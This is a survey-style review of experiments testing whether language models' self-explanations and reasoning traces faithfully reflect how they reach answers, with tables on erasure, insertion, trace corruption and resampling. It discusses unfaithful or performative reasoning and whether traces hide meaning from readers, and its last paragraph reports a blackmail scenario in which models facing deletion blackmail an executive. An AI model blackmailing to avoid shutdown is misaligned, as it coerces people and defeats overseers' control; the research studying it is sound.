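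*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) ran the counterfactual check on ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and also measured how much each model edited. Most edits were small. The share that changed the model's own answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and larger models more often edited the words that people had marked as evidence. When models had to identify the key words before editing, their edits were smaller and closer to the human markings but tended to change the answer less often.

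A model can produce a successful counterfactual without any self-knowledge, because almost anyone can turn a bad review into a good one. Madsen and colleagues concede that a model would pass the test if it imitated people well enough in both judging and editing. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) goes further and argues that many supposed tests of faithfulness measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another.

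### Missing information or damaged text

The main objection to erasure is that it leaves strange text. If a model's answer changes when the input becomes "The plot is [REDACTED] and the acting is [REDACTED]", the cause may be the loss of evidence the model relied on, or it may be the redaction marks themselves. Hase and colleagues showed with mask tokens that a model's response to input unlike its training data can depend on chance factors in training.

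Madsen and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the model that the text may contain redacted words. They also argue that the marks do no harm, because a redacted copy is normal input for the model that wrote it and gives results similar to those from word lists. This argument is weak because both kinds of altered text contain the same marks, and any harm from the marks would affect both.

Comparing the listed words with random ones is more informative. If blanking out ten random words changes the answer as often as blanking out the ten words on the model's list, the listed words matter no more than random ones. In ERASER's film reviews, erasing random words had about a third of the effect of erasing the words LIME chose, so the damage from erasing any words at all is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But many random words will be "the" or "of", and losing those may disturb a sentence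 less than losing its adjectives. Random words of the same kind as the listed ones would make a fairer comparison.

Another reply is to retrain the model. A method called ROAR masks the supposedly important words and trains the model again, so that it adapts to the gaps. If performance still falls, the drop is not due to unfamiliar gaps. But the retrained model may have learned to use other evidence, as happened in an experiment by Li and colleagues. They represented each word by 50 numbers and found that one of these, the 31st, dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, the 26th became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop. The original network depended on the 31st number, but the information was also available elsewhere. Retraining therefore shows whether the data contain a substitute for the erased words, not whether the original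 model used them.

Researchers can also avoid leaving gaps by replacing words with natural alternatives. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes the value of a concept in a question, such as a patient's sex or age, and compares how much this affects the answer with how often the model's explanations cite that concept. The altered question reads normally, but the result depends on the replacement. For example, changing "tedious" to "slow" may have no effect on a model's answer, even if changing it to "gripping" would have a strong one.

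### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

Free-text rationales often don't name particular input words, so there may be nothing to erase. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, therefore add words instead. They search for an insertion that changes the model's answer, then check whether the new explanation mentions it. If it doesn't, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer.

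In one example, the model reads about a man in a black suit playing an instrument and has to say whether this implies "A tall person in a suit". It answers "neutral". Changing "a suit" to "a blue suit" changes its answer to "contradiction". The new answer makes sense because the man's suit is black, but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the color.

Atanasova and colleagues tested versions of T5 that they had trained to write explanations. For 31% to 37% of inputs in e-SNLI and 49% to 59% in CoS-E, depending on the version, they found an insertion that changed the answer but that the explanation did not mention. They tried up to 32 insertions per input, and a longer search could have found more failures, so these figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness.

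They also devised a counterpart to the sufficiency test that builds a new input from the explanation. One explanation was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the model predicted that the first implied the second, so its stated reason was not enough to produce its original answer. The test works only when an explanation follows a pattern that a program can parse, and fewer than half of the explanations in e-SNLI did.

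The insertion test has a loophole. A model that copies out its whole input as an explanation will always mention the inserted word and get a perfect score. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore ask whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They also measure the size of the effect, because an insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can change the top answer, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not. Their measure is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before (P) and after (Q) the insertion:

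TVD = ½ × the sum over all answers of |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

With two possible answers, the first of these shifts has a TVD of 0.02 and the second 0.48. The final score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Copying the whole input into the explanation no longer helps, because the explanation then mentions every word regardless of its effect.

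The two tests can give very different results. When Llama 2 70B explained its answers to ECQA's common-sense questions, it left out the decisive insertion only 24% of the time, its best result on any dataset. But the correlation was 0.08, because the explanations repeated much of the question and so mentioned most insertions, important or not. On e-SNLI, it left out the decisive insertion 29% of the time, and the correlation was 0.41.

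A follow-up paper, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), covers 75 models. It treats each mention of a word in an explanation as a guess that the word changed the answer, and compares correct guesses with false alarms as the explanations get shorter or longer. Larger and more capable models did better on every measure, but even a fairly large one could fail badly. Given a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, Qwen2.5-72B assigned a 99.8% probability that the description did not settle whether the man was outdoors. When the researchers added the word "greyish" before "building", the model assigned a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

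Inserting words leaves no gaps in the text, and researchers can filter out odd results. In the 2024 study, Siegel and colleagues used a language model to keep only the most sensible fifth of their random insertions. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used GPT to write 20 coherent insertions for each input.

"Greyish" is hardly a reason to think that someone is outdoors. Perhaps it led the model to treat the building as seen from outside, and the sweeping then determined the answer. In that case the explanation would be incomplete but not invented. Atanasova and colleagues accept that an insertion can shift a model's attention to other words, but they expect this to be rare and think the explanation should mention the insertion anyway. That is reasonable if the explanation is supposed to account for the change in the answer, but less clearly so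 if it only has to account for the new answer, since the model's input in that session did not include the old text.

### Training models to report what erasure would do

Since erasure shows which words matter to a model, it can also supply training examples. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, replaced each word of an input with [REDACTED] in turn and picked the one whose loss most reduced the probability of the model's answer. From this word they built one-word explanations of the three kinds used by Madsen and colleagues. They trained two Tulu 2 models, which are based on Llama 2, on about 50,000 such explanations for each task and kind, mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples to preserve the models' other skills. An explanation passed if following it changed the model's answer. These are the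 pass rates for the 13B model before and after training:

| Explanation | Sentiment of social media posts | Pairs of sentences | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redact the word | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Edit one word | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both models, 15 of the 18 scores rose. Training on the correct answers to the tasks gave no comparable improvement. Few answers depend on a single word, which keeps the pass rates low. On a sample of social media posts, redacting the most influential word changed the 13B model's answer only 30.4% of the time. Because there are only two possible labels, redacting a different word could not change the answer more often, so a pass rate of 25.5% is fairly close to the limit.

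Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. After learning to list decisive words in social media posts, the 13B model improved by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics. It also got better at redacting and editing the posts, which it had not practised. Doi and colleagues point out that it chose different words for different tasks, such as "hate" for sentiment and "Iraq" for news, and suggest that it had learned more than a trick for passing the test. But a model could choose such words from general knowledge of which words signal a topic. The training examples also come from the same kind of redaction as most of the tests, so if the [REDACTED] mark distorts a model's answers, the model may just have learned to predict the distortion.

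*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by erasing a line whose removal leaves a normal text. The researchers, a different group from the one behind the 2016 work, added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions, borrowing from experiments on whether models admit to using hints. Removing the line returns the question to its usual form. They recorded how removing the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answers, then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and what it would become. The original model stayed fixed, so its behaviour could not drift towards the predictions.

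| Model making the prediction | Both parts right | New answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 35.3% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. Training helped the copy of Qwen much more than it helped Llama. Li and colleagues take this difference as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings.

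A simpler possibility is that the trained copy of Qwen answers the question without the hint and gives that answer as its prediction. Its answer would often match the original's because the two models have much the same knowledge and make much the same mistakes, whereas Llama's answer would often differ. The copy could then predict the result of the erasure without detecting how the hint had affected the first answer.

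## Cutting, corrupting and rewording a finished reasoning trace

A model that reasons before it answers can draw on both the question and its own reasoning trace. Researchers can alter the trace, just as they alter the question, to test whether the answer depends on the steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the trace in four ways that later studies still use.

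The experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of all Huhulians own at least one TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the model must find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that answer. Its traces averaged four sentences.

### Content, wording or extra computation

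A trace might help a model because of its content, its exact wording, or the extra computation the model does when it writes more text before answering. The four tests vary these factors separately.

*Early answering* cuts the trace off after each sentence in turn and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer matches the full trace's answer, the model did not need the remaining sentences to reach it. If the answer keeps changing until the end, it depended on those sentences as a group, though the test can't show whether the model needed their content or just their length.

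*Inserting a mistake* changes the content without reducing how much the model can write. Another model rewrites one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continues from there. In the TV example, the error changed 24% to 20%, and the model then calculated 6%. Since 6% was not among the choices, it answered 4.67%. A change in the answer like this one is evidence that the content matters.

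In the *paraphrase* test, a model that has not seen the question rewords the opening sentences of the trace, and the original model writes the rest. If accuracy falls even though the meaning is the same, the original wording itself was helping. Lanham and colleagues did not reword whole traces, because the last sentences nearly always state the answer and the paraphrase would have included it.

*Filler tokens* replace the whole trace with a string of dots, removing both its content and its wording. If the model does better with the dots than with no trace, the extra computation must be helping.

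Dots did not improve accuracy on any task and slightly lowered it on some. Paraphrasing made little difference on almost all tasks. This model therefore seems to have benefited mainly from the trace's content, but how much its answers depended on that content varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Early answering | Inserted mistake | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
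| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

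Each score in the second and third columns is the area over a curve. The curve plots how often the model keeps its original answer against the position where the researchers cut the trace or inserted the mistake. A score of 0.44 means the answer changed in roughly 44% of cases, averaged over all positions.

A model can depend on its trace without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA the trace changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected. Scores were also higher for inserted mistakes than for early answering on every task. Chance may explain part of this difference, because the model generates the rest of the trace again after the mistake and might have reached a different answer even without the mistake.

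Larger models depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Larger models also depended less on their traces in addition problems, and dependence fell as the problems got easier. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies less on a trace when it can already answer without one. If so, a low score may only mean that the question was easy for that model.

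### The same tests on reasoning models

Those results are from 2023 and cover traces of about four sentences. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write much longer traces full of guesses, checks and changes of direction. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into traces for six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the global facts section of MMLU.

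Each inserted step misquoted the answer options, either by moving them to different letters or by putting an error into the option favoured in the trace. A model passed if it pointed out the error and kept its conclusion, or if it accepted the error and changed its conclusion to match. The models' average pass rates ranged from 46% to 58% on GPQA and from 49% to 68% on MMLU.

How the mistake was framed made a large difference. On GPQA, QwQ-32B passed 40% of the time when options with the wrong letters appeared as an ordinary next step, and 69% of the time when they appeared as part of a change of mind. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models sometimes overlook an ordinary step and carry on as before, while a step that reconsiders earlier work makes them look again.

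They also changed the conclusion at the end of the trace and checked whether the final answer matched the new conclusion. For R1-32B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, it matched 41% of the time on GPQA and 82% on MMLU. For OR1, which is R1-32B with further reinforcement learning, it matched 30% and 50% of the time. The answers didn't always match partly because these models can keep reasoning after the trace, in the explanation that accompanies the answer. On GPQA, R1-32B gave a different answer about a third of the time when it had to skip that explanation.

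Xiong and colleagues count an answer as unfaithful when it differs from the altered conclusion, which seems too strict. Suppose most of a trace supports A, but its last line gives B without justification. A model that answers A may be relying on the trace more than one that answers B, since it has followed the argument rather than the last line.

Early answering gives clearer results for larger models. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) stopped the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at many points and made the models choose an answer. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, their choices often matched the final answer from the start. On GPQA Diamond, matches were much less common at first and gradually became more frequent, so the models seem to have needed the reasoning for those questions.

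A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the same partial traces and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning model had settled on. On MMLU, it lagged far behind the forced answers. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative* because the model keeps writing out deliberation after it has become confident of its answer. Some of the lag comes from the method, since Gemini was told to name no answer until the trace pointed to one.

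The trend with size also persists. Boppana and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the final answer from a model's activations partway through a trace. On MMLU, the classifiers worked early in the trace for the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. For a related model with 1.5 billion, their accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and still found that much of each remaining trace came after the answer had settled. They made three reasoning models answer after every sentence of a trace and recorded their confidence, which tended to jump rather than rise gradually. For gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest jump often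 came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for Gemma 4 26B, and 43% to 68% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b.

Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers on either side of the jump in gpt-oss-20b's traces. The answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. The comparison is uneven because in the first condition they also cut off everything after the jump, so the model had no later text to help it recover. In the second, they left all the earlier reasoning in place.

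*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that a trace cut just before a large jump in confidence often still led to the same answer, presumably because the model could work out the next step itself. A jump in confidence therefore doesn't prove that the sentence where it occurs was necessary.

Filler tokens have given more complicated results on newer models than they did in 2023. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler, including counting, Fibonacci numbers and animal names, on Qwen3.5-397B as it multiplied four-digit numbers. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model got every problem wrong, with or without filler. With ten examples, most kinds of filler greatly reduced its accuracy. Animal names also made it abandon the short answer format set by the examples, so some of the reduction had nothing to do with multiplication.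 A poor score with filler is therefore weak evidence that extra computation can't help.

### Copying the answer line

Many traces end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". A model given such a trace can copy the answer without using the steps, so tests that corrupt part of a trace are easy to misread.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, showed this with reference solutions to grade-school maths problems. Garcia corrupted one third of each solution at a time by swapping operators, such as plus for minus, and raising numbers by one. With Qwen 2.5-3B as the reader, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce it. The drop depended mostly on the sentence that stated the answer. When Garcia removed that sentence, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy by only 4 points. The model could still use the steps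 without the answer sentence, since it scored 96% with them and only 6% with the question alone.

Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line separately. These are the shares of correct answers from Qwen 2.5-3B:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct steps** | 100% | 40% |
| **Corrupted steps** | 95% | 2% |

For this model, the answer line mattered far more than the steps. Qwen 2.5-7B did even worse when correct steps were followed by a wrong answer line, answering none of 200 questions correctly. Qwen 2.5-32B, however, got 94 out of 100 right. It could answer only 30% of the questions without a solution, so it must have been using the steps. The wrong endings for the 7B model were more forceful, which may account for part of the difference.

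Removing the answer line can itself change the model's answer. In one version, Garcia replaced the line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", and Phi-3-mini then reversed the sign of its answer in 58 of 100 cases. Garcia recommends three checks for any such study: test the model on the question alone, find where the trace states the answer, and corrupt every part of the trace rather than just one.

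Copying also matters when models reread their own traces. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model its own traces for grade-school problems, without the formatted final answer. The model answered 75.5% of the problems correctly. When they also removed the last sentence and every other statement of the correct answer, accuracy fell to 41.2%. This drop overstates the effect of copying if the last sentence contained real calculation, and understates it if some reworded answers remained.

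Stating the answer in a trace also affects how confident a model is. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model answered maths questions about images, and the researchers scored how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0 meaning no better than chance. On one measure of confidence, the score was 0.52 without a reasoning trace and 0.12 with one. Masking mentions of the answer in the trace raised the score to 0.20, while masking the same number of random tokens lowered it to −0.03. The model may have been confident partly because the trace already contained the answer.

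### Numbers, connectives and hedges

Symbols and numbers usually come out as the most important words in a mathematical trace. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, repeatedly deleted whichever token the model could best do without. They judged this in two ways:

answer score = log P(answer | question, remaining tokens)

joint score = log P(remaining tokens and answer | question)

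They sorted the tokens of 1,000 grade-school traces into six classes. Under the joint score, equations and mathematical symbols survived longest, while pronouns and other references were removed early. Arithmetic written in words, such as "twice as many", also tended to be removed before symbols. Names, grammatical words and remarks about the reasoning were removed at about the rate expected from random deletion.

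The joint score reflects what the answer depends on, but it also rewards the method for leaving text to which the model assigns high probability. The differences between classes were smaller with the answer score. Singh and Hakkani-Tür warn against reading their rankings as an explanation of the model's internal computation.

Other studies find a similar pattern. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) scored short stretches of competition maths traces and labelled a sample by hand. Symbols were the main content of 98% of the highest-scoring stretches but 4% of the lowest-scoring ones, which contained more hesitation and filler. *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that nouns, verbs and other content words were more common among high-scoring tokens than low-scoring ones.

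Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the numbers in a trace are enough on their own for six reasoning models. The models did poorly when maths traces were reduced to bare numbers. When the researchers also restored the activations that the numbers had in the full trace, the models came close to their original accuracy on competition problems with only 10% to 20% of the tokens. But a model computes those activations after reading everything before the number, so they can contain information from the deleted words. On graduate-level science questions, keeping the numbers was no better than keeping random tokens.

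Papamichalis and Ruane's results let us compare connectives directly with everything else. They listed 71 connectives, such as "wait" and "thus", along with formatting marks, and treated all other tokens as content. The table shows the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model when it read three quarters of each trace, chosen in different ways.

| Tokens kept | Original trace | Trace without stated answers |
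|---|---|---|
| All | 75.5% | 41.2% |
| Content before connectives and formatting | 73.0% | 35.3% |
| Scattered at random | 58.9% | 21.5% |
| Least predictable tokens of any kind | 46.2% | 10.6% |
| One unbroken stretch, placed at random | 69.9% | 42.2% |

The model did much better without most connectives than without a random quarter of the tokens. Once the stated answers were removed, however, keeping an unbroken stretch of the trace worked better than keeping any selection of individual tokens. The gap was far wider when half of each trace was kept, and the model scored 40.5% with an unbroken stretch and no more than 16.5% with the best selection. Broken text is hard for a model to use whichever words are missing, so these experiments measure readability as well as the importance of each class of word.

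Connectives may also matter more to a model that is still writing than to one that reads the finished trace. Papamichalis and Ruane found that the choice of connective carried about 1.2 bits of information about the next content token. Different content tends to follow "wait" than follows "thus", but once that content is written, the connective adds little information.

The evidence on hedges is mostly indirect. Scalena and colleagues found many hedges after the point where the answer had settled, when cutting the trace made little difference. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), traces for one set of abstract puzzles contained more hedges when the answer was wrong, though a second task showed no clear difference. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that some discourse words are more likely in traces with correct answers and others in traces with wrong ones. These are correlations,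 and a model may hedge because it has made a mistake, in which case deleting the hedge would not correct the mistake.

### Looking for meaning hidden in the wording

If a trace carries information that an ordinary reader can't see, a paraphrase should destroy some of it. The results of Lanham and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, but the original model wrote the rest of each trace after the paraphrased part and could have put hidden information back. The experiment also used a 2023 model, so we can infer little from it about reasoning models that have had far more reinforcement learning.

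A fall in accuracy after paraphrasing does not prove that the original trace contained a hidden code, because a paraphrase can lose ordinary information as well. In Lanham and colleagues' example, the original trace about light and sound ends by choosing option C, and the paraphrase leaves that choice out. Before attributing the fall to the change in wording, one has to check that the paraphrase kept every number, condition and conclusion.

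Wording can also affect a model without hiding anything. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) changed the first word of a trace from "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" or "First". In one comparison with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, starting with "First" had a large effect on the length of the remaining reasoning and a small effect on accuracy. The average length fell from 2,759 tokens to 2,086, while accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.7%.

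Single words sometimes affect accuracy too. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) used paraphrases to pick out critical words early in 100 wrong traces. Replacing these words and letting the model continue improved accuracy much more than replacing random ones. Such words may simply mark the place where the reasoning went wrong.

Paraphrase scores don't always rise and fall with scores on the other tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trained models to do better on one test at a time. In one case, training for the inserted-mistake test raised that score by 0.095 and the filler score by 0.067, but lowered the paraphrase score by 0.058. A model that improves on one test has not necessarily become more faithful in general.

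### When altering the trace has no effect

If a model's answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted into its trace, the model may be ignoring the trace, as Lanham and colleagues suggest, or it may have read the trace and corrected the mistake. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found such corrections in every model tested, including those not specially trained to reason. One wrote, "However, the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%." Even so, inserted errors reduced success rates by an average of 78.1% for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 recovered much better than the others.

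Stronger models may therefore appear to ignore their traces because they are better at repairing them. Reading the continuation helps to distinguish ignoring a trace from repairing it, and Xiong and colleagues had a language model look there for explicit corrections. But a model may correct a mistake silently, for example by using the right number in its next step. Xiong and colleagues' scoring rule could then count this as a failure, because the model would appear to have accepted the mistake without changing its conclusion.

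Average scores can also hide the questions on which a trace matters most. An early-answering score of 0.12 could mean that every cut changed the answer on 12% of questions and no cut changed it on the rest, or that each cut had a 12% chance of changing the answer on any question. In the first case, the model depends completely on its trace for a minority of questions, probably the hard ones. Boppana and colleagues found a contrast between MMLU and GPQA that makes the first case a serious possibility, which is a good reason to report results by difficulty.

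Checks raise a similar problem. If a model rechecks its calculation and finds nothing wrong, cutting the check doesn't change the answer, but the same habit might have corrected a wrong answer in another trace. Boppana and colleagues found that changes of direction and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in traces where the model's confidence in its answer shifted a good deal, so at least some of this language seems to reflect real uncertainty. A low load shows that a sentence made little difference in one trace, but the model might still do worse if it never wrote such sentences.

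### Dependence without faithfulness, and the reverse

Even a perfect measure of dependence would not measure faithfulness, because a trace can be faithful without the answer depending on it. Suppose a model solves the sprint problem internally before it writes anything, multiplying 3 by 3 to get nine sprints and nine by 60 to get 540 metres, and then writes out exactly those steps. Early answering would give 540 at every cut, and the model might well ignore an inserted mistake. The answer would not depend on the trace, but the trace would still describe the calculation faithfully.

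A high load isn't sufficient either. Suppose a hint in the question leads a model towards B, and the model writes a persuasive argument for B that never mentions the hint. If the answer then follows from the argument, changing the argument will change the answer. The trace has a high load, but it leaves out why the model argued for B. Garcia's smaller models are a simpler example. When they copy the answer from the last line, it depends heavily on the trace but not on the steps that are supposed to explain it.

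A trace can also be useful without being valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used artificial grade-school problems in which a program can check every step. The share of correct answers that came with an invalid trace was 0.5% on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. Training on correct traces still made models much better at problems unlike those in training.

Lanham and colleagues accept that an answer can depend on an unfaithful trace, and that a trace can be faithful even when the answer does not depend on it. They argue only that a trace has fewer ways of being unfaithful if the answer was not fixed before the model wrote it. They had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning to compare with the trace, so they used each test to rule out one way a trace could mislead.

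## Regenerating a reasoning trace from a chosen sentence

A model may ignore or correct an edit that it would never have written itself. Resampling avoids this, because the model writes both the replacement sentence and everything after it.

### Scoring one sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues score a sentence in five steps:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model write 100 continuations, each ending in an answer.
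2. Discard the continuations whose first sentence means much the same as the original.
3. Cut the original trace just after the sentence and have the model write 100 continuations from there.
4. Count how often each final answer occurs in the two sets.
5. Calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers.

The continuations from step 3 can be reused in step 1 for the next sentence, so a trace needs about 100 continuations per sentence rather than 200.

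Step 2 uses a small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Two sentences count as different if their similarity is below 0.8, the median similarity between an original sentence and its replacement.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = the sum over all answers a of P(a) × log₂ [P(a) / Q(a)]

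Here P is the distribution of answers after a different sentence, and Q is the distribution after the original one. The result is the average extra surprise, in bits, for someone who expects answers in proportions Q when they come in proportions P. It is never negative, and it is 0 if P and Q are identical.

One of the test problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Suppose the model answers 19 and 20 equally often after a different sentence, but answers 19 in 80% of cases after the original. Then:

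D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ −0.34 + 0.66 = 0.32 bits

If the original sentence had instead lowered the share of 19s to 20%, the score would also be 0.32 bits. The score therefore doesn't show whether a sentence led the model towards the right answer or away from it.

In the actual trace, the model first multiplied five digits by four and got 20. The right answer is 19, because the binary form of the first 6 begins with a zero that doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal and then working out the binary digits. The share of continuations with the right answer had been falling over the previous sentences and rose sharply at this one. Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements for sentence 13. Two led to the right answer, and one of those also proposed converting to decimal. Step 2 is meant to discard replacements like that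 one because they keep the original idea.

### Why plans score higher than calculations

Bogdan and colleagues call this score *counterfactual importance* and compare it with *forced-answer importance*, which uses early answering to measure the KL divergence between 100 answers forced just before a sentence and 100 forced just after it. Sentence 13 scores low on forced-answer importance because the model has only just decided to convert the number and still gets the problem wrong if it must answer at once. The later calculations score higher, although the model was likely to do them once it had chosen the plan.

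The main experiment used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten competition maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences, and GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. The analysis left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

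Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, but plans and expressions of uncertainty (including changes of direction) ranked above calculations and recalled facts in counterfactual importance. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

The filter in step 2 may partly explain the low counterfactual importance of calculations. An embedding model may well rate two calculations as highly similar when they differ only in one digit. The filter would then discard continuations in which the model got the calculation wrong, which are the ones most likely to change the answer. Consistent with this, replacement calculations counted as different less often than replacement plans did. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements. Small samples also tend to inflate KL divergence, which would raise the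 scores for calculations, so the size of the net error is hard to judge.

Bogdan and colleagues use the same continuations to measure how a sentence affects later ones. They take the share of continuations that contain a given later sentence, or one very like it, when the earlier sentence is kept, and subtract the share when the model has replaced the earlier sentence. In a problem about the digits in page numbers, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made each of five later checks 25 to 32 percentage points more likely, while a sentence adding up the number of 4s made one later recount 22 points less likely.

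### Two measures based on attention

The other two measures in *Thought Anchors* use the model's attention weights. A model has many *attention heads*, each with its own set of weights. Bogdan and colleagues averaged these weights over whole sentences, ignoring sentences that were very close together, and found that some heads, which they call *receiver heads*, concentrate on a few sentences throughout the trace. These heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and very little to calculations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used the same measure on the smaller R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and also found that many influential sentences were plans or reflections.

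Self-checks received a lot of attention but had low counterfactual importance, as one would expect if most of them find nothing wrong.

To test whether receiver heads matter, Bogdan and colleagues disabled some of the model's 1,920 heads. Disabling the 512 most concentrated heads lowered accuracy on 32 problems from 64% to 28%. Disabling the same number of other heads, matched by layer, lowered it to 37%. When they disabled only 256 heads, the two results were closer, at 49% and 53%.

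The third measure tests whether a sentence had any effect, which high attention alone does not prove. It blocks all attention to one sentence and records how much the model's token probabilities change in each later sentence. Because the text stays the same, this *attention suppression* captures only the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between. The disadvantage of suppression is that the model has to process a trace with a hidden sentence, which is as unfamiliar an input as a trace with a gap.

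The three measures agree only weakly. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.22 between receiver-head attention and resampling, 0.20 between suppression and resampling, and 0.19 between attention and suppression. The first two were positive in 18 and 19 of the 20 traces, respectively, so the agreement is probably not due to chance. Bogdan and colleagues consider it substantial, given that the measures capture different things and resampling is noisy. But it is too weak for a measure that takes less computation, like attention, to replace resampling.

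Some of the agreement may also arise because sentences close together tend to affect each other more, whatever they contain. The correlation between suppression and resampling rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared suppression scores for QwQ-32B with the logical links between steps visible in the text. The scores predicted those links better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest steps.

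### When a removed idea comes back

If a sentence is removed but its idea returns later in the trace, the answers may hardly change, so the sentence appears to have a low load even if the idea matters a great deal. Macar and colleagues studied this in the blackmail scenario, where the model is an email assistant that learns that it will be wiped at 5pm and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, and resampled each sentence 100 times.

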